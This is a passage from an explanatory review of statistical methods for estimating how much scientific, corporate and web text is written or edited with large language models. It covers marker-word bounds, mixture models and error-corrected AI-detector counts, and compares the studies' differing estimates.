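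*b* ≥ (*q* − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

This bound is never lower than the gap, because it is the gap divided by 1 − p_human, which is at most 1.

Holzwarth and colleagues use the word "these" as an example. In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of the abstracts they studied, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. The older method subtracts one from the other, which implies that at least 17% of abstracts were AI-assisted. The new method divides that difference by 67%, the share of abstracts predicted not to contain the word, which gives 25%.

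The extra 8 points come from edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Suppose that 330 of 1,000 abstracts would contain the word without LLMs, but 500 do. An LLM then has to add it to 170 abstracts. Since about a third of the abstracts it edits would already have contained the word, it has to edit about 250 in total, including some 80 that would have had the word anyway. This assumes that the LLM puts "these" into every abstract it edits that would otherwise have lacked it.

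### From a bound to an estimate

That condition is unrealistic for one word but more realistic for a large set, because a text that an LLM has edited very likely contains at least one of several hundred words that LLMs favor. As the set grows, p_LLM approaches 1 and the bound approaches the true share.

p_human also approaches 1, because most human authors will use at least one of the words. The denominator then becomes tiny, and small errors in the projection turn into large errors in the result. Suppose 95% of documents contain at least one word from the set and the trend predicts 80%. The bound is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. If the trend should have predicted 82%, the bound is 0.13/0.18, or 72%. But if 98% of documents contain a word from the set and the prediction is 94%, the bound is 0.04/0.06, or 67%, and correcting the prediction to 96% reduces it to 0.02/0.04, or 50%.

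Holzwarth and colleagues therefore look for a set of words that is large but not too large. They order the 379 style words from the earlier study by frequency and try 19 cutoffs. They discard any cutoff that gives a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, then choose the one with the highest bound. The choice matters because a set of the 200 rarest words gives a bound of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than half the bound from "these" alone.

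At the best cutoff, *q* was usually close to 1. If nearly all documents contain a word from the set, then nearly all the AI-assisted ones must, so p_LLM is also close to 1. Holzwarth and colleagues conclude that the bound is tight enough to serve as an estimate of the AI share. This assumes that p_LLM is very close to 1. In the example with 95% and 80%, a p_LLM of 0.98 would mean a true share of 83%, not 75%.

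They also tested the procedure on simulated data, with 100,000 documents per year and 500 marker words. It recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points at every level, while the largest gap fell far short. This confirms the arithmetic, but the test was easier than the real task because the simulated human frequencies stayed the same over time, leaving no trend to project, and each word appeared independently of the others. Real authors who like one ornate word tend to like others, which makes it harder to find a set of words with at least one in every document.

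Anyone reusing the method should take the standard error formula from the published code. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* points out that the formula printed in the paper leaves out two squares that the code includes.

### How one paragraph counts the whole paper

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1.19 million open-access papers in English from PubMed Central. They used only papers with the usual introduction, methods, results and discussion. The estimated AI share of full papers was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and it reached 89% in December 2025. For abstracts alone, the estimates for the same periods were 9%, 31%, 53% and 68%.

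Wang (2026), in the news report *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance"), writes that Kobak first thought his team had made a mistake. The report attributes the rise in the 2024 estimate for abstracts, from 13.5% to 31%, to the new method. Some of the rise may instead reflect the different sets of papers, since the earlier study covered all of PubMed and the later one only open-access papers with a standard structure.

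The figure of 89% is easy to misread because a paper counts as AI-assisted if an LLM changed any part of it. A 5,000-word paper is AI-assisted even if ChatGPT only smoothed out one paragraph of the discussion. If that edit adds one marker word that the paper would otherwise have lacked, the paper adds as much to *q* as one that ChatGPT wrote entirely.

To compare sections of different lengths fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the analysis on one random passage of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, from each section. These are the estimates for December 2025:

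| Part of the paper | Whole text of that part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The 40% in the bottom row is a better guide than the 89% to how much of the text LLMs have touched. Together, the two figures also imply that LLM editing is concentrated, with some papers getting a lot of it and others none. A paper with sections of median length has about 19 such passages. If LLM editing fell on passages at random, editing 11% of them would be enough to touch 89% of papers, and editing 40% would leave almost no paper untouched.

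Estimates of LLM editing are highest for discussion sections and lowest for methods sections. This is plausible because methods sections consist largely of quantities, product names and standard phrases, and authors often adapt them from their previous papers. But such text may also give an LLM fewer places to insert words like "crucial", so part of the difference could arise because word counts miss more of the editing in methods sections.

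No version of the calculation measures how much an LLM contributed to a passage. Andrew Gray of University College London told Wang that current tools can't distinguish text that AI generated in full from text whose grammar it polished, which makes it hard for journals to screen out low-quality generated papers.

### Countries and native speakers

Holzwarth and colleagues also sorted full papers by the country of the first author's institution. The estimated AI share for 2025 was 85% in South Korea, 82% in China and 80% in Taiwan. It was 39% in the United States and 28% in Britain, where the standard error was 7 points. The share was 37% across countries where most people speak English natively and 72% across all others.

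These estimates use one fixed set of 251 marker words so that the countries can be compared. Before LLMs, at least one of those words appeared in 92% of papers from the mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. Holzwarth and colleagues call this "strong linguistic convergence". Many of the marker words are fairly advanced vocabulary, so a plausible explanation is that chatbots now give writers outside the mainly English-speaking countries words they would not have thought of, such as "exacerbating".

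However, the measure itself forces some convergence. Once almost every paper in both groups contains at least one of the words, the two percentages must be close, because neither can exceed 100%. Papers from one group could still use three times as many of these words as papers from the other. The figures show that the gap between native and non-native writers has closed in the share of papers using at least one of the words, but not that the two groups now write alike.

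The country figures also reveal that the tighter bound assumes authors who use LLMs would otherwise have used marker words as often as everyone else. Suppose instead that a corpus has two equal groups, and that without LLMs, all papers in the first group and 60% of those in the second would contain a marker word. An LLM edits half of the second group's papers, a quarter of the corpus, and puts a marker word in each. The share of all papers with a marker word rises from 80% to 90%, and the formula gives 0.10/0.20, or 50%, twice the true share of LLM-edited papers. The plain gap of 10 points is still a valid lower bound.

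Real authors differ less than this but in the same direction, because the countries with fewer marker words before 2023 are mostly the ones that now seem to use LLMs most. The average of the 37% and 72%, weighted by each group's number of papers, is about 61%, but the same words give 68% for the whole corpus. Papers without a recorded country and changes in where papers come from could explain some of that difference. The rest may well be this bias, in which case the headline figures are a few points too high.

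### Other estimates for scientific papers

*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* applies the 2025 method of Kobak and colleagues to another field and estimates that AI influenced 26.9% of abstracts in 2025, up from 15.3% in 2024. The 2025 figure is the average of 28.5 points for a set of 69 rare words and 25.4 points for five common ones, such as "enhance" and "insight".

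The estimated AI share of Korean abstracts depends heavily on the formula. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* finds that 60% of abstracts from the first eight months of 2026 contained at least one of 47 Korean marker words, against an expected 27%. The gap implies an AI share of at least 33%. The tighter bound divides that gap by 0.73, the expected share of abstracts with none of the words, which raises the figure to 45%. Choosing a new set of words to suit the tighter bound raises it to 72%.

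Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto estimated the AI-assisted share of full papers across many fields at 12% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Siler compared the density of marker words in papers from before and after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that this method undercounts because it assumes that the densities in human and AI-assisted papers never overlap. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares 1.1 million published papers with samples that an LLM wrote.

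Research on astronomy papers reached a similar result to the work in biomedicine, using a different method. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) counts marker words in 207,111 full papers. It takes the human rate from papers published before 2020 and the AI-assisted rate from the 392 papers that disclose using an LLM. The study finds a trace of LLM use in more than half of recent papers, although only 0.81% of papers from 2025 disclose any, or about one disclosure for every 66 papers with a trace. The study extends the human rate past 2020 under three different assumptions and acknowledges that "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it" (quoted in telescoper, 2026, *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*).

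Estimates that don't rely on word counts vary widely. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing. Holzwarth and colleagues regard this as agreeing with their result, but the share of AI-assisted papers could be well above the share of people who use LLMs, because a paper with six authors counts as AI-assisted if one of them used an LLM. Far fewer authors say so in print. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM.

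*How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (NTU, 2026) reports a much lower figure from the AI detector Pangram, which classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers that Richard She analyzed. This does not necessarily contradict the 77% figure for the same year, because a detector that looks for LLM-written passages may not flag a human-written paragraph in which an LLM changed only a few words. But the gap is a good reason to check how much AI involvement any such estimate requires before it counts a paper.

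### Deleted words and newer models

Authors can keep a ChatGPT draft out of the count by deleting every marker word, but deleting only the notorious ones isn't enough. Few people would think to delete "these" or "potential", and one such word puts a paper in the pooled count. If many authors edit thoroughly, p_LLM drops below 1 and the estimate is too low. The underestimate may be larger for native English speakers, who, as Kobak and colleagues point out, may be better at noticing when an LLM's wording sounds unnatural. Some of the difference between the estimates for Britain and South Korea could therefore come from how thoroughly authors edit rather than how often they use LLMs.

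Authors seem to be adapting their word choice. In astronomy, the excess of marker words fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026, and *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* attributes this to authors avoiding words that would give them away. Its statistical model allows the trace of LLM use to fade over time, so a fainter trace does not automatically count as less use. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* cites earlier work by Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta, in which "delve" became less common after people began discussing it, while less famous markers continued to become more common.

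The models have also changed. The Korean study examined the English abstracts that accompany the Korean ones. At least one of 33 well-known English markers appeared in about 10% of these abstracts before 2023, 41% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. The share containing "merely" rose from 1.2% in 2024 to 7.1% in 2026. *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer models such as GPT-5 favor "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and that both words rose clearly above their predicted frequency only from 2025.

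A list of words from 2024 will therefore miss more and more AI-assisted text. Researchers can pick new markers each year, but if they pick the words that rose most and then measure the rise in the same papers, they will include some words that rose by chance. The Korean study avoids this by choosing its words in one half of the journals and measuring them in the other. Its estimate for 2026 was 72% when it also set the frequency cutoff in the first half, and 81% when it set the cutoff in the half where it took the measurement.

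## Estimating the AI share from samples of human and AI text

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth and colleagues) sets p_LLM, the proportion of AI-assisted documents that contain a given word, to its maximum of 1 because nobody can observe the real figure. Another approach is to generate AI text and count how often words appear in it. For *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) collected peer reviews that machine-learning conferences had received before ChatGPT, then had an LLM write reviews from papers and the conferences' review questions. They then looked for the mixture of human and AI sentences that best matched the reviews submitted after ChatGPT's release.

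### Fitting the mixture

Let P(*x*) be the probability of a sentence *x* in human writing and Q(*x*) its probability in AI writing. If a proportion α of the new corpus is AI text, the probability of the sentence there is

(1 − α)P(*x*) + αQ(*x*)

Most sentences occur only once, so nobody can measure P or Q for a whole sentence. Liang and colleagues build them from single words. If *p*(*t*) is the proportion of sentences in the human sample that contain the word *t*, then

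P(*x*) = product of *p*(*t*) for every word present × product of 1 − *p*(*t*) for every word absent

Q works the same way with the AI sample. The estimate is the α between 0 and 1 that makes the whole new corpus most probable, which means the α that maximizes

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(*x*) + αQ(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences. For reviews, the vocabulary was every adjective except technical terms, because adjectives gave steadier results than other kinds of words.

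Suppose instead that the vocabulary has only two words. "Notable" appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and "crucial" in 5% and 20%. The new corpus has 10,000 sentences:

| Words in the sentence | Probability if human | Probability if AI | Sentences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1% | 2% | 48 |
| Only "notable" | 1.9% | 8% | 312 |
| Only "crucial" | 4.9% | 18% | 752 |
| Neither | 93.1% | 72% | 8,888 |

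At an AI share of 20%, 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%, of sentences should contain both words. That is 48 sentences, which matches the observed count, and the other three counts also match exactly. L is 112 higher at a share of 10% than at a share of zero, 140 higher at 20% and 119 higher at 30%, so the estimate is 20%. Real counts don't fit this neatly, and a computer has to search for the best value.

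The calculation estimates the overall AI share without identifying who wrote any particular sentence. Even among the 48 sentences with both words, eight are human-written in this example. A detector that flagged all 48 as AI would be wrong about those eight, but the estimate of the overall share can still be right.

Words that LLMs avoid are useful too, because an author who deletes "delve" from a draft is unlikely to think of restoring the words an LLM removed. In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) used a related method that fits changes in word frequency. They found that "is" and "are" became more than 10% rarer in arXiv abstracts during 2023. When they had GPT-3.5 revise computer-science abstracts from before ChatGPT, the two words became 14% and 17% rarer.

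### Blends of known composition

Multiplying the word probabilities assumes that words occur independently, which is untrue of real prose. The method therefore needs testing on text whose AI share is known. Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews so that the AI share ranged from 0% to 25% in 5-point steps, then checked whether the estimates matched. The human reviews have to predate ChatGPT, or nobody could be sure of the true share.

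They took their human word frequencies from the 2018–2022 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and their blends from the 2023 reviews, which were finished before ChatGPT came out. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share. For CoRL, a robotics conference that was not used in the fitting, they were within 2.4 points. The best conventional detector they tried was off by as much as 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 elsewhere.

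For scientific papers, Liang and colleagues made the test harder by fitting their model to papers from 2020 and testing it on blends made with papers from January to November 2022, so the test included at least a year of ordinary change in how scientists write. The errors stayed below 3.5 percentage points.

When a sample contains no AI text, any error makes the estimated AI share too high, because estimates can't go below zero. The method estimated a share of 1.6% for ICLR 2023 reviews and 2.4% for computer-science abstracts from November 2022. A later estimate of 2% or 3% is therefore not evidence of AI use.

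Liang and colleagues report that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones, so subtracting the floor from later estimates corrects them only roughly. Suppose blends with true shares of 0% and 25% are estimated at 3% and 23%. An estimate of 21% is nine tenths of the way from 3% to 23%, which corresponds to a true share of 22.5%. Subtracting the 3% floor would give 18%.

The floor can also be low on average but high for some fields and countries. For *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) had GPT-4o mini rewrite up to 2,000 abstracts from 2020 for each of 234 combinations of country and field. They pooled all the originals into one human sample and all the rewrites into one AI sample, then used these to estimate the AI share of journal abstracts from 2021, when it should have been practically zero. The estimate averaged 4.4%, but it was below 1% in mathematics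 and physics and 17% in economics and management. It was 9% for the United States and at most 1% for Russia.

Under this method, an estimate of 17% for economists could mean that none of them used an LLM, because their ordinary prose already resembled the AI sample. When Wu and Yao gave each combination its own pair of samples, the average floor hardly changed, but the standard deviation across groups fell from 5.2 points to 1.6. For abstracts from 2025, the combined samples gave higher estimates of AI use in the United States and Britain, and lower ones in Russia, Brazil and Japan, than the separate samples did. Liang and colleagues fit each scientific field separately, which accounts for differences between fields but not between countries.

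### From peer reviews to press releases

The first study estimated that LLMs had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four conferences. The highest figure was for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, whose reviewers probably knew LLMs best. Estimates were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. Reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals showed no significant rise.

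The study of scientific papers ran up to September 2024. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, then applied the method to complaints that Americans had made about financial companies, corporate press releases, LinkedIn job postings and United Nations press releases. These are some of the estimates from the three studies:

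| Text | Before ChatGPT | Later estimate | Date of later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews | 1.6% | 10.6% | 2024 conference |
| CoRL reviews | 2.4% | 6.5% | 2023 conference |
| Computer-science abstracts | 2.4% | 22.5% | September 2024 |
| Mathematics abstracts | 2.5% | 7.7% | September 2024 |
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% | 17.7% | August 2024 |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 23.8% | September 2024 |
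| Job postings by small firms | 0–2% | 5–10% | October 2023 |

The estimated AI share of text in UN press releases reached 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. The estimate was only 3–4% for job postings from firms of all sizes. Large firms post most vacancies and may reuse old advertisements, which would leave less new text for an LLM to write.

All of these are shares of sentences. The share of documents with any AI text could be much higher, as with the 255-word passages and full papers in biomedicine. If 22.5% of sentences were AI text and were scattered at random over abstracts of eight sentences each, 87% of abstracts would contain at least one.

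### Why similar abstracts gave 35% and 18%

Geng and Trotta estimated that AI's share of computer-science abstracts on arXiv was about 35% in the period ending in January 2024. An early version of the study by Liang and colleagues gave 18% for February 2024. Both studies used mixture models and data from arXiv, and growth in AI use over the extra month would have made the second estimate higher, not lower. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* cites the two estimates as evidence that such results depend strongly on the choice of model and prompt.

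A single word can illustrate the reason. By the earlier formula, the estimated AI share α is the word's rise above its human frequency, divided by the difference between its AI and human frequencies. In the two-word example, "crucial" appears in 8% of the new sentences, 5% of human ones and 20% of AI ones, so α is 3/15, or 20%. If a different prompt had produced an AI sample with "crucial" in 25% of sentences, the estimate would be 15%. If the word had appeared in only 15% of the AI sentences, the estimate would be 30%. The estimate rises as the AI sample gets closer to human writing, because it then takes more AI text to explain the same change.

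Geng and Trotta told GPT-3.5 to "revise the following sentences". Liang and colleagues had an LLM reduce each paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from it. They chose this method because an LLM that starts from only a title invents results, and because some scientists may work from outlines themselves. Rewriting from an outline probably changes the wording more than revising does, which would explain why Liang and colleagues' estimate is lower. It may not explain the whole gap, since the two teams also used different words and statistical procedures.

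The two figures therefore measure AI use in different units. Geng and Trotta say theirs is relative to one simple prompt and could exceed 100% if authors used prompts that changed the wording more. Neither figure is the share of text that an LLM has touched. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts in each of five fields, their estimates rose by only about one percentage point. They intended this because they wanted to measure substantial changes, not spelling and grammar corrections.

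Tests on blends of human and AI text don't show whether the method works with other models or prompts if the same model and prompt produced both the AI sample and the AI text in the blend. A fairer test changes the model or the prompt. In the study of reviews, estimates stayed accurate when Liang and colleagues changed the prompt. The method also worked when the AI sample came from GPT-3.5 and the reviews from GPT-4, and when the LLM expanded a reviewer's bullet points into full prose. But when Geng and Trotta tested on abstracts made with a more specific prompt, most estimates were too high, though the errors were small when the AI share was low.

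These results suggest that the method still works across different ways of having an LLM write most of the text. It works much less well when the AI sample is heavily rewritten and the real authors use LLMs only for light editing, or the other way round. Researchers rarely know which kind of use is more common in their corpus.

### Whether AI use leveled off in 2024

Liang and colleagues found that AI use in the complaints, press releases and job postings rose steeply in 2023 and then almost stopped growing. The estimated share for complaints was 15.3% in August 2023 and only 17.7% a year later. For newswire press releases, it peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was slightly lower in September 2024. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people who wanted to use an LLM may already have been doing so, or that text from newer models may have become harder to distinguish from human writing.

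If the AI sample is outdated, the estimated AI share can stay flat while the true share doubles. Suppose people write "crucial" in 5% of sentences, an old model in 20% and a new model in 10%. At first, the old model writes 20% of the text, so the word appears in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%, of sentences. Later, the old model writes 10% of the text and the new one 30%. The word's frequency is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.3 × 10%, which is again 8%. A researcher whose AI sample comes from the old model will estimate an AI share of 20% both times, though the true share has risen to 40%.

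Something like this happened in arXiv abstracts. When *Beyond Via* fits the abstracts with samples from several generations of models at once, the share of text resembling GPT-3.5's rises and then falls, while the overall influence of LLMs grows. Authors also changed their habits. Geng and Trotta's follow-up, *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), dates the decline of the best-known marker words to April 2024, soon after Liang and colleagues publicized four of them. It argues that authors were probably removing the words themselves, because a change of model would have taken longer to show up.

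This probably doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because growth in complaints and press releases had slowed by late 2023, months before authors began dropping those words. GPT-4 was available by then, but the test on reviews suggests that a switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would not have hidden much AI text. The method also still detected growth in 2024, when its estimate for computer-science abstracts rose from 18% in February to 22.5% in September.

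The slowdown of late 2023 was therefore probably real, at least in part. The flat estimates for 2024 are less trustworthy, because newer models and more careful authors would both have lowered them. There is also little sign that the AI share in science leveled off for good, since the estimates by Holzwarth and colleagues, which don't depend on an AI sample, kept rising steeply through 2025. Those estimates don't show what happened to complaints or press releases, whose writers may have behaved differently.

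Old AI samples remained in use in 2026. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), a study of American research grants, still takes its AI sample from GPT-3.5. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) uses word frequencies that Liang and colleagues had published earlier to study papers and peer reviews. Those frequencies come from abstracts, so applying them to reviews also mixes two kinds of writing. The paper dates the human abstracts to before November 2023. Unless 2023 is a mistake for 2022, the human sample includes nearly a year of writing from after ChatGPT's release.

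*Beyond Via* shows one way to update the method. It has models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic revise 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, each with a short prompt and a long one. For every word, it divides the observed frequency by the frequency that the trend up to 2021 predicts, and then looks for the shares that best satisfy

observed / predicted ≈ human share + Σ (share of each model and prompt × its frequency ratio)

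For each word and model, the frequency ratio is how often the word appears in the model's revisions divided by how often it appears in the originals. The estimated influence of LLMs is close to zero before October 2022, as it should be. But different models write so similarly that the calculation can attribute text to the wrong model and still fit the data almost as well. This should affect the total less than the split between models, provided that the samples include the kinds of models and prompts that authors use.

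## Correcting AI detectors with pages from before 2022

Word counts and mixture models work best on uniform text, such as abstracts, and web pages are much more varied. A plumber's home page, a recipe and a court notice share little vocabulary, so it is hard to estimate how often an ordinary page would have contained "crucial" without AI. Researchers who study the web therefore usually run an AI detector on each page and count the pages it flags.

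A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted texts that it correctly flags. Pages from before 2022 are good for measuring the false-positive rate because hardly any contain AI text, so nearly every flag is a false alarm. For the same reason, researchers can't use these pages to measure sensitivity and need text they know an LLM produced.

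### Trained classifiers and predictability scores

One kind of AI detector is a classifier trained on labeled examples. Its developers collect texts they know were written by humans or by AI, then adjust a neural network until its output matches the labels. Pangram, which makes the commercial detector Pangram 4, also offers Open Pangram, a classifier that anyone can download. Open Pangram scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated).

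Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so their prose is usually more predictable than a person's. But some human writing is predictable too, and LLMs use unusual words when writing about some subjects. Binoculars allows for this by using two similar models. It measures how unpredictable the text is to one model, then divides that by how unpredictable the other model's next-word predictions are to the first. A low ratio is a sign of AI writing. The method needs no labeled examples, but it can mistake famous texts and old Wikipedia articles for AI output. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to look for AI-written websites, and its false alarms included a site that hosts the Bible.

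The two kinds of detector differ most on text that people and LLMs wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested both on 258 essays and scientific texts that participants had written with current LLMs. The LLMs typically supplied about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%. Both flagged about 72% of the fully AI-generated English text in an older test collection. An "AI share" from Binoculars therefore leaves out much of the joint writing that Open Pangram would include.

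### The correction formula

If *a* is the AI share, *s* the sensitivity and *p* the false-positive rate, the share of pages that the detector flags is

*f* = *as* + (1 − *a*)*p*

The first term is the AI-assisted pages it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *a* gives

AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 350 of 1,000 pages. Visokay and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 72.5% for Open Pangram on fully AI-generated English text. Their first average, 89.9%, included texts from the collection Pangram used to train the detector. The table shows what the 350 flags would mean at both sensitivities and at three false-positive rates. They found two of those rates, 4.5% and 28.5%, on English-only and bilingual pages respectively.

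| False-positive rate | AI share if sensitivity is 72.5% | AI share if sensitivity is 89.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 38% |
| 4.5% | 45% | 36% |
| 28.5% | 15% | 11% |

In the bottom row, most of the flags are false alarms. If 148 of the 1,000 pages are AI-assisted, a detector with 72.5% sensitivity catches 107 of them and wrongly flags 243 of the other 852.

Sensitivity can also change quickly. He and Govindan used Binoculars to identify whole sites that consist mostly of AI text, judging each site by 15 pages. In 2025 their method missed about 2% of the test sites they had made with Wix, a commercial website builder. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the method missed all 67 new test sites. It also missed every site they made with several LLMs released that year, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Rechecking the detector on old human pages would not have revealed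 the problem, because its false-positive rate had not changed.

Pangram's commercial detector did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in a comparison of new Wix posts with human-written pages from 2014. But He and Govindan estimate that running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Large studies therefore tend to use free detectors and correct for their errors.

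### Five million web pages

Visokay and colleagues did this with 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 sites in 71 Common Crawl crawls, the latest from August 2026. They removed menus and other layout text and kept pages with at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words. They ran Open Pangram on every page, and Binoculars on pages with some English.

They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of the human writing in standard test collections. On the 30 control crawls from before 2022, however, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. A correction that relied on the test collections would have assumed less than a quarter of the actual false-positive rate. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of page:

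| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English-only, most widely linked sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
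| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The bilingual pages matter because they make up a quarter of the study's pages. Many may be mostly in one language, since Common Crawl can record both languages for a German page with an English menu or footer. Binoculars flagged few of the bilingual pages, so the cause of the false alarms is specific to Open Pangram.

The high rates probably reflect false positives rather than unrecognized machine text on the old web. When the researchers checked 20,100 old pages with Pangram 4, it flagged only two. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or 8%, but neither of those two.

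Visokay and colleagues then estimated error rates and AI shares together in one statistical model. In the model, the false-positive rate varies with a page's language, length, domain ending and how widely other sites link to it. After weighting the results by how common each kind of page is in the crawl, they estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

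The estimate was 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for bilingual pages and 17.0% for pages without English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. For the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, the estimate was 27.5%, compared with 11.6% for the most widely linked ones. Differences in language, length and domain ending explain little of that gap.

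### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is narrower than the real uncertainty. A rise in flags after 2021 can come from more AI text or more false alarms, and the false alarm rate in 2026 can't be measured directly because no collection of pages from that year is known to be human-written. False alarms could become more common if websites adopted new templates or people began to write more like LLMs. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed once, at the end of the control period, and then stayed the same.

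On that assumption, different versions of the model put the August 2026 share between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in error rates gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a smaller trial, the researchers let the error rates drift gradually instead. The estimate at the end of the series then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they could not tell from the data which assumption was better. It would be a strange coincidence if the false-positive rate had begun a years-long climb just when ChatGPT appeared, unless LLMs had influenced human writing. The growth in AI text is therefore hard to doubt, but the exact level in 2026 is less certain than the interval suggests.

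The model also adjusts the 72.5% sensitivity from the test collections to fit the web pages, which made it much higher. For some groups of pages with English text, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate was 97%, so the fitted sensitivity must have been at least 97% in the control period. The change after that period lowers it to roughly 93%. With a false-positive rate of 4.5%, using 72.5% instead would raise an estimate of 33% for English pages to about 43%.

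Binoculars was meant to provide a second, independent reading, and on old pages its false alarms were unrelated to Open Pangram's. But in the latest crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. One likely reason, suggested by He and Govindan's tests, is that many of those pages came from LLMs whose output Binoculars can't recognize. The model treats Binoculars as barely better than chance, so the estimate of 24% depends mostly on Open Pangram.

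A smaller problem is that the corrected share for December 2021 is still 1.9%, although Pangram 4 found almost no AI text in the control crawls. The model seems to count some of the old false alarms as real AI text, and the same error could add one or two percentage points to the later estimates.

### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Pew Research Center used the same detector, Open Pangram, on the same archive and found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. Pew drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 crawls, beginning in January 2021, and reported the share that the detector flagged, without correcting for its errors.

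The missing correction explains only a little of the gap between Pew's 10% and 33%. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the correction raises Pew's 10% to 12.6%. The sensitivity would have to be as low as 28% for the correction to raise it to 33%.

The two studies also cover different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of all captures. If the same proportion of English pages were too short and none of those contained AI text, the share among all English pages would be 19% instead of 33%. Pew's sample may also include pages that combine English with another language. If it does, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is about 28% before adjusting for short pages.

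Pew ran the detector on Common Crawl's body-text files, which omit code and images but keep menus and footers. A page with a few AI-written paragraphs among the menus and footers may not score high enough to be flagged. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their own setup would flag 13% to 19% if they included all English captures and kept the layout text. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range.

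The choice of threshold may account for much of the remaining difference. Pew counted any page that scored 0.2 or more, a cutoff it chose so that its results would resemble those of Pangram 3.3, an earlier commercial version. That cutoff flagged about 1% of old English pages, compared with 4.5% in the other study. A looser threshold catches more AI text but also produces more false alarms. The extra false alarms alone could explain roughly the gap between 10% and 13%, but not the gap to 19%.

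Pew checked its results by running a second detector, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 of the pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most pages are human-written and both detectors leave most pages unflagged. If each flagged a random 5% of pages, they would still agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good enough to confirm a trend, but the detectors still disagree about many individual pages.

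Both studies find that AI text is most common on commercial sites, but their estimates for universities differ. In Pew's data, the flagged share of .edu pages rose only from 0.6% in early 2021 to 1.0% in early 2026, a difference of a few pages in samples of under 2,000. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share on .edu sites rose 4.9 percentage points. Their estimate is less reliable than Pew's because it includes other languages and partly reflects the model's assumptions about small groups.

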